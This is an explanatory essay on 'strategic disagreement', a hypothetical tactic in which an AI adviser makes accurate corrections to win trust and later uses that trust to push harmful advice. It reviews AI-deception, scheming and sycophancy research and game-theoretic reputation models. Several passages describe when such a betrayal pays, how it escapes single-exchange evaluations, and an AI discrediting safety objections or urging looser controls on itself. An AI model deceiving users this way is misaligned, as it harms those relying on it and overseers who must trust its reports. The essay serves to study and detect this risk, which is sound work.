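# Strategic disagreement as a way for deceptive AI systems to gain trust

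## What strategic disagreement would be and what must be true for it to work

Strategic disagreement is a possible form of deception in which an AI system occasionally contradicts the people it advises, they trust it more as a result, and it later uses that added trust to persuade them of something false or harmful. Researchers have studied these steps separately, in work on advice, persuasion, fraud and the training of language models. No one has published a case of a deployed system carrying out the whole sequence, so the tactic remains hypothetical.

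An adviser, whether a person or an AI system, engages in strategic disagreement when it contradicts a user because doing so increases its later influence. The user is whoever decides whether to follow the advice. The adviser may have planned the tactic, or training may have selected for the habit without any intent.

Suppose a manufacturer's finance director consults an AI adviser every day. Over eight months, it tells her that she has counted a supplier's invoice twice, that a forecast uses last quarter's exchange rate, and that a lease belongs in a different year. She checks the ledger each time and finds that the adviser is right. In the ninth month, it recommends putting most of the company's cash reserve into a single investment vehicle. The recommendation is bad, but she has no quick way to check it, and the loss will take a year to appear. She follows it, partly because the earlier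 corrections convinced her that the adviser doesn't just tell her what she wants to hear.

Most writing on how AI systems win trust describes agreeable behaviour. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists politeness, shared interests, mimicry, flattery, sycophancy, and talk of a relationship with the user as model features that build trust and rapport, but it does not list disagreement. The closest named risk to strategic disagreement is "Trust Building for Exploitation", one of twenty in a taxonomy from *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a model that builds credibility in order to do things its users would not otherwise have permitted, and compares this to a long con. Its warning signs are exceptional early helpfulness, requests that gradually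 test the user's limits, and reminders of past help, but not contradicting the user.

Both draw on an older idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarised on the LessWrong page *Treacherous Turn*, that an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. An AI that uses strategic disagreement doesn't need to become unstoppable, because the finance director moves the money herself.

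### What makes true corrections deceptive

The adviser's deception began with statements about the invoices that were all true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition by Ward and colleagues under which true statements or deliberate silence can be deceptive if the victim ends up acting on something false. *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), similarly defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and does not require that the system literally have beliefs or goals. The finance director falsely believes that an adviser so frank about the invoices will be equally frank about the cash reserve.

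Judging this strategy therefore requires looking at the whole sequence of messages, because a single one will look fine. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, call a signal deceptive when the receiver's response benefits the sender, the response makes sense given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own. The correction about the invoice does not meet the last condition. A series of signals can still meet their definition of "sustained deception", in which the receiver's beliefs remain inaccurate over many steps in a way that benefits the sender. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases and rules of thumb or misrepresents information. Each correction is rational persuasion, but the series is manipulation because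 it exploits the rule of thumb that someone willing to contradict you must be honest.

### Correction, contrariness, flattery and error

An honest adviser might have sent the finance director exactly the same messages for eight months. But it would flag the double-counted invoice whether or not she gave it credit, and would object just as readily to a bad plan for the reserve. A strategic adviser corrects errors when doing so benefits it, and misleads or keeps quiet when its own aim is at stake.

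Plain error is hard to rule out, because a system that is good at bookkeeping and poor at investment would also be expected to produce eight months of good bookkeeping followed by one terrible investment tip. Chen and colleagues offer three observable signs that a falsehood works as a strategy rather than being accidental. The behaviour becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and when experimenters intervene on it, what users believe and do measurably changes. These signs were written for false statements but can be applied to true ones as well. The finance director has only one adviser and one bad tip, which is too little evidence to apply them, but someone comparing thousands of such advisers could check, for instance, whether the bad tips cluster where the adviser stands to gain.

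Strategic disagreement takes more than a contrarian tone, because the adviser must be able to pick points where it is right and the user can see that it is right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. The two rates are correlated across models, so a model that seldom gives in to users may simply be stubborn. A stubborn adviser would have objected to the finance director's correct entries too, and she would have seen from her ledger within a week that it was wrong.

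Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats that loss of accuracy or judgment as essential, so warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not qualify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) considers only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. In both sycophancy and strategic disagreement, the effect on the user determines what the system says, although the two appear to be opposites. One adviser could do both, praising the finance director's judgment of people while correcting her arithmetic.

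### A plan or a habit

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then tune it using human preferences. People compare pairs of its answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers that the program scores highly. This last stage is a kind of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system toward whatever earns reward.

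Such a process can produce very different systems that behave alike. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three. A "schemer" has some long-term aim and behaves well in training because that leads to influence later. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or something close to it, such as continued deployment. A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower drives and habits that together happen to score well. Any of the three might correct invoices. The schemer does it to be trusted with the reserve. The kludge has no such purpose, but it might have habits of fixing small mistakes and sounding sure about large recommendations, which together cause harm when a user has learned to defer to it. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour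 after release.

How training could strengthen a habit that nobody asked for is fairly well understood. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off the text of an answer, the change in its average level T over one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. If the answers that training makes more likely also tend to show the trait, the trait spreads, whether or not the reward ever mentions it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that played no part in the reward rose when it went along with answer quality and fell when it went against it. When no answer showed the trait, it could not move at all. So a habit of disarming candour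 could hitchhike on something else that raters like, but it has to turn up in the first place.

The habit of correcting people is strategic only if training selected it because it made them readier to accept what came afterwards. If training strengthened the corrections because they were accurate and raters rewarded accuracy, the result is a good, honest adviser. It will often be hard to establish which reason applies. Kumarage and colleagues concede that their own behavioural tests cannot tell a deliberate choice from a learned association.

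### Credibility, trust and reliance

Credibility is the user's belief that the adviser is both honest and competent, but a user can believe one without the other. If the adviser insists that the lease belongs in another year and is wrong, the finance director may reasonably conclude that the adviser says what it thinks but does not understand leases.

Trust is what users say or feel about an adviser, and reliance is how often they follow its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone and reliance as acting on their advice. Researchers need both terms because trust and reliance can differ. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they took the AI's recommendation (r =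 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. A study that only asks people whether they trust a blunt chatbot therefore doesn't show whether they would follow its advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A user with calibrated reliance follows advice more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly proposes judging reliance by whether the adviser could be expected to do better than the person would have done alone, rather than by how the advice turned out.

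By that standard, the finance director's conduct looks almost sensible. As far as she could observe, the adviser's track record was perfect. But that record came entirely from questions where the stakes were low for both her and the adviser, and she then relied on it for a question with very high stakes.

### How bad it could get

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that many of the feared harms from unreliable or misaligned AI happen only if somebody believes the system or acts on what it says. A tactic that makes a system more credible is therefore worth worrying about for reasons well beyond one company's reserve.

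One difference between a human swindler and a deceptive AI system is scale. A swindler who wins a finance director's confidence can ruin her firm, but a single language model can advise ten thousand finance directors. If training gave every copy of the model the same flaw, the copies may all give bad recommendations in the same month. Banks and insurers that could absorb these firms' failures one at a time might not survive them all at once.

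Gaining the trust of a few users could be enough to cause serious harm if those users had enough power. Kumarage and colleagues note that the potential harm grows with the access and authority that trust brings, and they describe a model that quietly discredits safety objections when talking to executives while appearing compliant to engineers. If the user were a regulator or the head of an AI company instead of a finance director, and the AI's recommendation in the ninth month were to loosen controls on the AI itself, the mistake of following it may be impossible to undo. Park and colleagues class this kind of outcome as loss of control, separate from malicious use such as fraud.

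The same tactic could serve a merely commercial purpose. An AI adviser could earn your trust by criticising your spreadsheet and then steer you into an overpriced fund, as a bad salesman would. The usual remedies would be to complain, seek a refund or change supplier. The National CIO Review's *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams* describes a week-long experiment in which 46% of participants agreed to download an app recommended by an AI, compared with 18% when a human recommended it. The AI persuaded them by building rapport, and an unwanted app is a small loss. Whether a case stays this minor depends mostly on whether users consult different advisers, can reverse their decisions and see bad results early.

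### Four links

For strategic disagreement to be a worrying threat, disagreement must raise the system's credibility, that credibility must carry over to later false advice, training must be able to produce and reward the pattern, and evaluations must miss it. If any of these conditions failed, that would considerably reduce the threat. The exception is the training condition, because a person could deliberately build or instruct a deceptive adviser to use the tactic.

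Whether disagreement raises credibility depends on what the speaker risks or gives up by disagreeing. The promise "I will always be frank with you" is cheap talk, a statement that binds no one and that a dishonest adviser can make as easily as an honest one. A costly signal is an act that reveals a quality in the actor because it requires more risk or sacrifice from those who lack the quality than from those who have it. Contradicting a client might qualify, since it risks annoying her and an incompetent adviser would often be shown to be wrong. But an adviser with larger plans gives up little by correcting an invoice.

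Trust gained through disagreement must also carry over to the false advice. This is a separate condition, because a user could admire an adviser's candour about invoices and still get a second opinion on the reserve. Game theorists describe the user as trying to infer the adviser's type, a fixed hidden trait such as honesty or opportunism, from what the adviser does. This inference depends a good deal on outcome feedback, meaning information from outside the conversation on whether the advice was right. The finance director had such feedback for every invoice but had none for the investment until the money was gone. Jones and colleagues found that people came to rely more on accurate AI assistants than on inaccurate ones only when they received outcome feedback, though the experiments varied the assistant's accuracy and not its willingness to disagree.

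Training seems to work against strategic disagreement in two ways. First, it can push models toward sycophancy. El-Sayed and colleagues note that tuning on human approval can do this, and even an incentive to look reliable may have the same effect. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Under some conditions, this makes answers close to the user's own view the safe choice, even though nothing in the model rewards agreement. Second, the payoff from disagreement may come too late for training to reinforce the whole strategy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to learn to switch to another option after the usual one failed, and found that training strengthened the switch only if it succeeded often enough during training. In the finance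 director's case, the payoff comes eight months after the first correction, so a training process that scores single conversations would never score the two together. It could still reward the corrections in some conversations and the confident recommendations in others.

An adviser like the finance director's would do well on many evaluations. Kumarage and colleagues count "avoids disagreement even when the user is factually wrong" among the signs of sycophancy, and this adviser does disagree when the user is wrong. Their 1,052 test scenarios are single exchanges, which they acknowledge cannot fully represent risks that emerge gradually over a long dialogue. In slides on their OpenDeception framework, Wu, Gao and colleagues criticize existing evaluations for examining outcomes after the deception has happened and overlooking how the user's trust changes along the way. An evaluator would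 have to follow the finance director's adviser for most of a year, and then know independently that the investment was bad, to catch it.

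## When contradicting someone is a believable signal

The finance director trusted her adviser partly because it was willing to contradict her. Economists and biologists have worked out when behaviour like this should convince people, mostly by studying job applicants, birds, newspapers and government advisers. Their models seem to conflict, because some imply that contradicting a person makes an adviser look honest and others imply that it makes the adviser look incompetent.

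### Signals that cost something

An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education she has. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer could infer productivity from education, even if education did not make people more productive. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y, counting money, time and effort, and costs the more productive workers only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

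The less productive workers will skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 1.5, a less productive worker would spend 1.5 for a raise of 1, while a more productive worker would spend only 0.75. Only the more productive workers enrol, so the employer is right about what a diploma means. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer couldn't use a diploma to tell them apart.

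*Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) makes a similar argument about animals. A peacock's long, bright tail attracts predators and slows his escape, so a peacock that survives with one has passed a test that a weaker bird would probably have failed. A peahen who prefers long tails is therefore hard to deceive. Zahavi added that a female can judge a male by watching him for a long time, which may be why warbler species in which the sexes look alike take longer to pair.

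Biologists still dispute his version of the idea. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it is a mistake to think signals are honest because they are costly to produce. Spence's condition doesn't depend on signals being honest for that reason. The diploma separates his workers because it costs one group more than the other, so even a very expensive diploma wouldn't separate them if it cost everyone the same.

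Spence notes that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling, so his theory covers an AI adviser that contradicts users from a habit it learned in training as well as one that does so as part of a deliberate plan. He also points out that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one ability but no easier for people with another. Similarly, contradicting a user might be good evidence that an AI is skilled at bookkeeping but no evidence that it has good intentions.

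### Talk that costs nothing

A chatbot can type "I disagree" as easily as "I agree", so its disagreement may be cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, uses that term only for statements that cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can be credible but do not generally lead to efficient results.

How much a listener should believe depends on what the speaker wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a better-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports, in effect, only which range the truth falls in. For example, a broker who gains a little whenever a client invests more might say only that a fund's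 prospects are poor, fair or good, because the client would discount any exact figure as inflated. Messages become less informative as the parties' aims diverge, until they convey nothing (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026, *The Confidence Game*).

A strategic adviser and the finance director both want invoice errors corrected. She wants accurate books, and the adviser benefits when she sees it correct them. Crawford and Sobel's model would therefore predict that the adviser's statements about invoices are informative. The adviser's and the director's interests diverge on the cash reserve, so she should give its recommendation there little weight. But the receiver in the model knows how far the sender's interests differ from her own, while the finance director has to guess this from the invoices.

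She can also check some of the adviser's statements and not others. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) sorts most economic models of direct communication into two families. In one, the facts are verifiable, so a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, the cheap-talk family that Sobel and Crawford helped to found, a speaker can lie without penalty. If the adviser says she has counted an invoice twice, the claim is verifiable because she can check the ledger. The claim that an investment is safe is cheap talk, at least until the results come in.

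### What disagreement costs an AI adviser

When a chatbot contradicts users, they may rate the answer badly or switch to a more agreeable product, and further training on their ratings may make such disagreement rarer. These risks make disagreement a believable signal only if they deter the chatbots that users want to avoid.

The risks of contradicting a user should deter a flatterer, which depends on the user's approval. They should also deter an incompetent adviser if the user checks its answers. On questions with two possible answers, an adviser that is right 60% of the time gives four times as many wrong answers as one that is right 90% of the time, and a user who looks things up will soon notice the errors.

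An opportunist that can wait is much harder to deter. Suppose an honest adviser and an opportunist would lose the same small amount of goodwill by pointing out the misdated lease. Spence's condition already fails because their losses are equal, and the difference in their gains makes the problem worse. Both kinds of worker in Spence's example gain the same raise of 1, but an adviser that will eventually misdirect a company's cash reserve may gain far more from being believed than one that will just go on doing the books. If the finance director's trust were worth 50 to the opportunist, it would readily make the correction even at a loss of 1.5, twice the honest adviser's loss of 0.75.

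This argument assumes that the opportunist gives enough weight to the future. A system that responds only to this week's ratings would have no reason to mention the lease. Arghal and colleagues tested a related trade-off by putting a language model in a two-round game. The model earned a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it, and it was told its true chance of success on each task. Admitting low confidence could lose it the current fee but protect its reputation for the next round. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and did so more often when the current fee counted for more. Admitting a weakness differs from telling a user that she is wrong, but both give up some immediate benefit for a better reputation. This model made that trade fairly often, even though the game rewarded it only for getting work.

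### Why an unexpected objection is convincing

People tend to discount advice from someone with a known leaning, and to take notice when that person advises the opposite. Calvert formalised this in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), showing that a rational decision maker may do best to consult sources that share her leanings. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a policy recommends against it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

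The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model from *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), which builds on Calvert's. A project has an unknown net benefit that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and +10. A minister and her adviser each add a personal leaning to that figure and want the project to go ahead if the total is above zero. An adviser with no leaning says yes whenever the benefit is positive, so his yes implies an average benefit of +5 and his no an average of −5. An enthusiast with a leaning of +6 says yes whenever the benefit is above −6, so his yes implies an average of only +2. But his no implies that the benefit lies between −10 and −6, for an average of −8.

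Now suppose the minister has a leaning of +6 as well. If the neutral adviser says no, the minister still expects 6 − 5 = +1 and goes ahead. If the enthusiast says no, she expects 6 − 8 = −2 and stops. The neutral adviser's objection is worthless to her because it could never change her decision.

Users who think of chatbots as flatterers are in a similar position. They expect agreement, so they learn much more from an objection. Any single system's disagreement should therefore become more persuasive as the industry's reputation for sycophancy gets worse.

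Unlike the minister, who knows which way her adviser leans, the finance director only assumes that the chatbot leans towards pleasing her. She therefore treats a correction as something it said against its own interest. If it actually aims to influence what happens to the reserve, she is wrong to credit it with acting against its interest.

### Why contradiction can look like incompetence

Someone who is fairly sure of a fact has reason to doubt a source that denies it. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built a theory of the press on this point in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). A later survey by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (2014), contains a simple version of the theory.

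A newspaper is either excellent or ordinary. An excellent paper sees the truth and prints it, while an ordinary paper's information is correct with probability π. Readers believe that one of two possible answers is true with probability p, which is above one half. An excellent paper would contradict them with probability 1 − p. An honest but ordinary paper would contradict them more often, because it makes mistakes, and most of its mistakes fall on questions where the readers were right. Readers who see a contradiction should therefore lower their opinion of the paper.

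An ordinary paper that wants a good reputation will respond by suppressing some of what it finds. The share of contradicting reports that it replaces with agreeable ones is

b* = (2p − 1)(1 − π) / [p(1 − π) + π(1 − p)].

If readers are 80% sure and the newspaper's information is 90% accurate, b* is about 23%. Suppressing that share of its contradicting reports lowers contradictions from 26% of all its reports to 20%, the rate readers would expect from a newspaper that was never wrong. A newspaper with 60% accuracy would suppress about 55% to reach the same rate.

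Readers in this model want the truth rather than flattery, but until they learn the truth, they have to judge a newspaper's accuracy against their own opinions. In the 2006 paper, a monopoly newspaper distorts less as its readers become more likely to find out the truth, and stops distorting when they are certain to. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that this is why bias is lower in reporting on weather, sport and election results than on, for example, how a fiscal stimulus affected the economy. They add that a competing newspaper can also reduce bias, since readers can check one against the other.

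An AI adviser faces the same pressure to agree with its users whenever they judge it by what they already think. They have to judge it that way on a long-term investment, because the result won't be known for years, but they can check its work on an invoice right away.

### One disagreement, two conclusions

In Calvert's model, the decision maker knows how her adviser is biased and learns about the question, whereas readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model already have a view on the question and use it to learn about the source. A user of an AI system is often unsure of both its honesty and its ability, and Arghal and colleagues note that a single observation can move beliefs about the two in opposite directions.

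Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the user is 80% sure of hers. A candid adviser always gives its own view and is right 90% of the time. It contradicts her when she is right and it is wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), and when she is wrong and it is right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), which makes 26% of the time in all. A flatterer contradicts her 5% of the time. She starts out thinking that the two kinds of adviser are equally likely. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how probable it made the thing she saw, so after one disagreement,

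P(candid | disagreement) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.05) ≈ 0.84.

Her belief that the adviser is candid has risen from 50% to 84%, although she doesn't yet know which of them was right.

Now suppose that she takes its candour for granted and wonders whether it is right 90% of the time or only 60%. The weaker adviser would contradict her (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 44% of the time. Starting again from even odds, the same disagreement gives

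P(competent | disagreement) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44) ≈ 0.37.

After the adviser contradicts her, her belief that it is competent falls from 50% to 37%. If she then checks and finds that the adviser was right, her belief rises to 60%, because the probability of a correct contradiction is 0.18 for a competent adviser and 0.12 for an incompetent one. If she finds that it was wrong, her belief drops to 20%, because the corresponding probabilities of a mistaken contradiction are 0.08 and 0.32.

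A user who has both doubts can combine the two calculations. The table assumes that she starts with even odds on each quality, that the two qualities are independent, and that a flatterer's rare disagreements are unrelated to the truth.

| What the user has seen | Candid | Competent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One agreement, unchecked | 41% | 53% | 23% |
| One disagreement, unchecked | 88% | 39% | 33% |
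| One disagreement, adviser right | 94% | 59% | 56% |
| One disagreement, adviser wrong | 83% | 25% | 17% |

The last column matters most because credibility requires both candour and competence. An unchecked disagreement only slightly raises the chance that the adviser has both, while one that turns out to be correct more than doubles it. With these accuracy figures, even the small gain occurs only if the user started out less than 70% sure that the adviser was candid rather than flattering her. If she was already 95% sure, the chance would fall from about 48% to 37%, because she would mostly take the disagreement as a sign that the adviser was wrong.

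The theory therefore predicts that an adviser who disagrees gains a reputation for candour but loses some of its reputation for competence, unless the user checks and finds that it was right. In the game that Arghal and colleagues describe, the user learns how well the agent performs only when she delegates a task to it. Similarly, a user who dismisses a correction without checking it learns nothing about the adviser's accuracy, though she may still conclude that it is candid.

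How much a disagreement lowers the user's estimate of the adviser's competence also depends on how sure she was beforehand. If she is only 50% sure of her answer, competent and incompetent advisers contradict her equally often, so a disagreement does not lower her estimate of the adviser's competence, and it raises her estimate that the adviser is candid from 50% to 91%. An adviser seeking influence would do well to object where the user has no firm opinion, or where she can quickly confirm that it is right, as with double-counted invoices.

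These figures leave out the opportunist. Suppose the user thinks her adviser is equally likely to be candid, a flatterer, or an opportunist that behaves just like a candid adviser until the stakes are high enough. After one disagreement, the flatterer's probability drops from 33% to 9%, and the other two each rise to 46%. Further disagreements would all but rule out the flatterer but leave the other two equally likely, no matter how often the adviser was right according to the ledger. Only a question that those two would answer differently can distinguish them, and the finance director did not ask one until the ninth month.

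## Models of advisers who build a reputation and then spend it

For eight months, the finance director could not have told from the ledger whether the adviser was candid or an opportunist waiting for a bigger gain. Economists have modelled how long such an opportunist would wait and what would make the wait worthwhile. Their answers depend on how much the adviser would gain by lying now compared with what it could gain from the user's trust later.

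### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she does not know. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She can judge only by conduct, so an adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy tends to do the same while the stakes are low, because lying then would gain little and would expose the enemy. When the stakes are high, the enemy lies, and she stops believing the enemy. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this as the usual pattern in such models, in which the adviser first builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it.

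A two-round game with payoffs from *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) shows how high the stakes must be. In each round, the truth is either 0 or 1. The adviser knows which and sends a message, and the user then picks a number between 0 and 1, trying to get as close to the truth as possible. An enemy adviser earns the square of the user's error, which is 1 if she believes a lie completely and ¼ if she ignores the message and picks ½. The second round counts S times as much as the first, and the user initially assigns probability α to the adviser being a friend.

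Suppose she expects even enemies to tell the truth in the first round. An enemy that lies at once earns 1, but she then ignores it, so it earns only S/4 in the second round. An enemy that tells the truth first earns nothing in that round. Its honesty doesn't change her opinion, because a friend would have sent the same message, so in the second round she moves her answer a fraction α of the way towards whatever the adviser tells her. A lie then earns α²S. Waiting pays if α²S > 1 + S/4, which means

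S > 1 / (α² − ¼).

If the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend, an enemy will wait for the second question if it matters at least 2.6 times as much as the first. At 60%, the second question must matter at least 9.1 times as much. At 50% or less, some enemies won't wait, however much the second question matters.

If a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the adviser is a friend, a truthful first message raises that belief, because some enemies lie in the first round. The more the second round matters, the less often enemies lie in the first, and the less she learns from a truthful message. If the two rounds matter equally, an enemy lies in the first round 68% of the time, and a truthful message raises her belief to 76%. If the second round matters twenty times as much, an enemy lies in the first round only 15% of the time, and a truthful message raises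 her belief to just 54%.

The finance director's reserve was worth far more than any invoice, so the adviser's honesty about invoices was weak evidence of what it would do with the reserve. She might have learned more by letting it advise on gradually larger sums, since an enemy might then have betrayed her over a smaller one. But if she had raised the sums too quickly, an enemy would have had a reason to keep waiting.

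### Lies that look like mistakes

The enemy in Sobel's model can betray only once, because a false message proves that it is an enemy. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as company insiders and stock-market gurus. A wrong tip could then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that it is dishonest.

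Suppose an investor is 80% sure that her adviser is honest. An honest adviser is right 90% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but reverses it in one message out of three, so it is wrong about 37% of the time. After one wrong message, her belief in the adviser's honesty falls to 52%. In Sobel's model it would have fallen to zero. Four correct messages in a row then raise her belief to 82%, slightly above where it started, and the opportunist can lie again.

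In *Trust and betrayals*, Pei (2021) also studied a patient player who benefits from betraying people who trust him. Even in his best equilibrium, he earns less than he would if he could commit to a fixed mixture of honoring and betraying their trust. He can profit from repeated betrayal, but he has to give up some of that profit to keep people trusting him.

Users of AI systems are more like Benabou and Laroque's investors than Sobel's decision maker, because even an honest AI system makes mistakes. If the finance director's adviser had lost her a tenth of the reserve rather than most of it, it could have apologised, gone back to correcting invoices and tried again a year later.

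### When a correction is worth its cost

An adviser that contradicts a user pays a cost c today, such as annoying her or getting a lower rating. In return, the chance that she follows a later recommendation rises from p to p + Δp. Let V be the prize if she does follow it, and let δ be the discount factor, the fraction of its full value that a later gain is worth to the adviser today. The adviser expects δpV if it keeps quiet and δ(p + Δp)V − c if it speaks up. It should therefore contradict her if

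δ × Δp × V > c.

Suppose a user starts with even odds that her adviser is candid and even odds that it is competent. She is 80% sure of her own answers, and the possible advisers are as accurate as in the earlier calculations. One correction that she checks and finds correct raises the chance that the adviser is both candid and competent from 25% to 56%. Assume that she will follow a big recommendation in the ninth month with a probability equal to that belief, and that she hasn't considered that a candid adviser might be an opportunist. The prize is 50, and the adviser makes one correction a month, each of which reduces its payoff by 1.5. A gain loses 5% of its value for each month it is delayed. The last column adds a 10% chance each month that the user leaves.

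| Correction | Her belief afterwards | Rise in points | Value to the adviser | Value if she may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 56% | 31 | 10.37 | 4.46 |
| 2nd | 69% | 13 | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| 3rd | 77% | 8 | 3.01 | 1.60 |
| 4th | 84% | 6 | 2.47 | 1.46 |
| 5th | 88% | 5 | 1.98 | 1.30 |
| 6th | 92% | 4 | 1.53 | 1.11 |
| 7th | 94% | 3 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| 8th | 96% | 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Each of the first six corrections gains the adviser more than the 1.5 it loses by making it, but the last two do not, because by then the user is nearly convinced. If she may leave, only the first three are worth making. An adviser in its last conversation with her gains nothing from a correction unless it can also make its big recommendation in that conversation.

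If the finance director resigns in the eighth month, the adviser loses the trust it has built with her. But her successor starts at 25%, so a first correction one month before the big recommendation is worth 14.8, compared with 0.84 for an eighth correction to the old director. A strategic adviser would therefore correct new users more often than established ones. An honest adviser's rate of correction would depend only on how many mistakes users made, so an evaluator with enough records could look for the difference.

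In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) found a similar pattern in a two-round game where a biased adviser wants the same decision whatever the facts. If the adviser cares equally about both rounds, it pushes for that decision every time. If it cares ten times as much about the second round, it sometimes tells the truth in the first, mainly when its reputation is neither very good nor very bad. At either extreme, one more message would hardly change what the decision maker thinks of it.

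### When honest advisers give bad advice

Morris was mainly interested in how concern for reputation affects a good adviser. One of his examples is an investor whose financial adviser may share her aims or may be trying to unload surplus stock. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely, the adviser's information is right 75% of the time, and a biased adviser always recommends buying. If the adviser recommends buying and is right, her belief in the adviser's good faith still falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased adviser would have been more likely to recommend buying. If the recommendation is wrong, her belief falls to 20%. If the adviser recommends against buying, she becomes certain of the adviser's good faith, whatever happens to the stock.

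A good adviser who expects the investor to consult her on bigger decisions later has a reason to oppose a purchase she thinks is sound. The investor knows this and gives her objection less weight. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough to the good adviser, the advice in the first round conveys no information.

An AI adviser whose users suspect it of flattery is in much the same position, with a flatterer that approves of every plan taking the place of the stock seller. An honest adviser loses some trust whenever it approves of a plan, even if the plan succeeds, and gains trust whenever it criticises one. It might therefore criticise good plans just so that users will listen to its good advice later. That is also strategic disagreement, although the adviser means no harm. As users realise this, they will have less reason to believe any criticism.

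Two of Morris's assumptions make this effect stronger than it would probably be in practice. The investor already knows how accurate the adviser's information is, so a mistaken objection does not make the adviser look incompetent. She also knows which way a bad adviser would lean. If a bad adviser might mislead her in either direction, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth does not hurt a good adviser's reputation. Concern for reputation also benefits the investor by making bad advisers lie less and helping her learn which kind she has. Morris finds that its overall effect on her can be good or bad.

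*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a case in which an expert's concern for reputation destroys all the value of the expert's services. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the example. Each motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic has made but not which ones the cars needed, so they stop hiring him after enough new engines in a row.

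Now consider an honest mechanic who is one engine away from losing all his customers, and whose next car really does need an engine. If he replaces it, nobody will hire him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he harms this customer but proves that he isn't the bad type. Suppose that the right repair is worth u to the customer, that the wrong one costs her w, and that the honest mechanic cares about her interests as if they were his own. If δ is now the weight he gives to all later customers together, the wrong repair is better for him when

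(1 − δ)(−w) + δu > (1 − δ)u, which means δ > (u + w) / (2u + w).

With u = 1 and w = 2, the mechanic would do the wrong repair if he gave later customers more than 75% of the weight. Customers can work this out, so they will not hire him when he is one engine away from the limit. The engine that brings him to that point would therefore also lose him all later customers, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first customer. Wolitzky shows that a sufficiently patient mechanic never gets any work if customers would always hire one who had proved his honesty.

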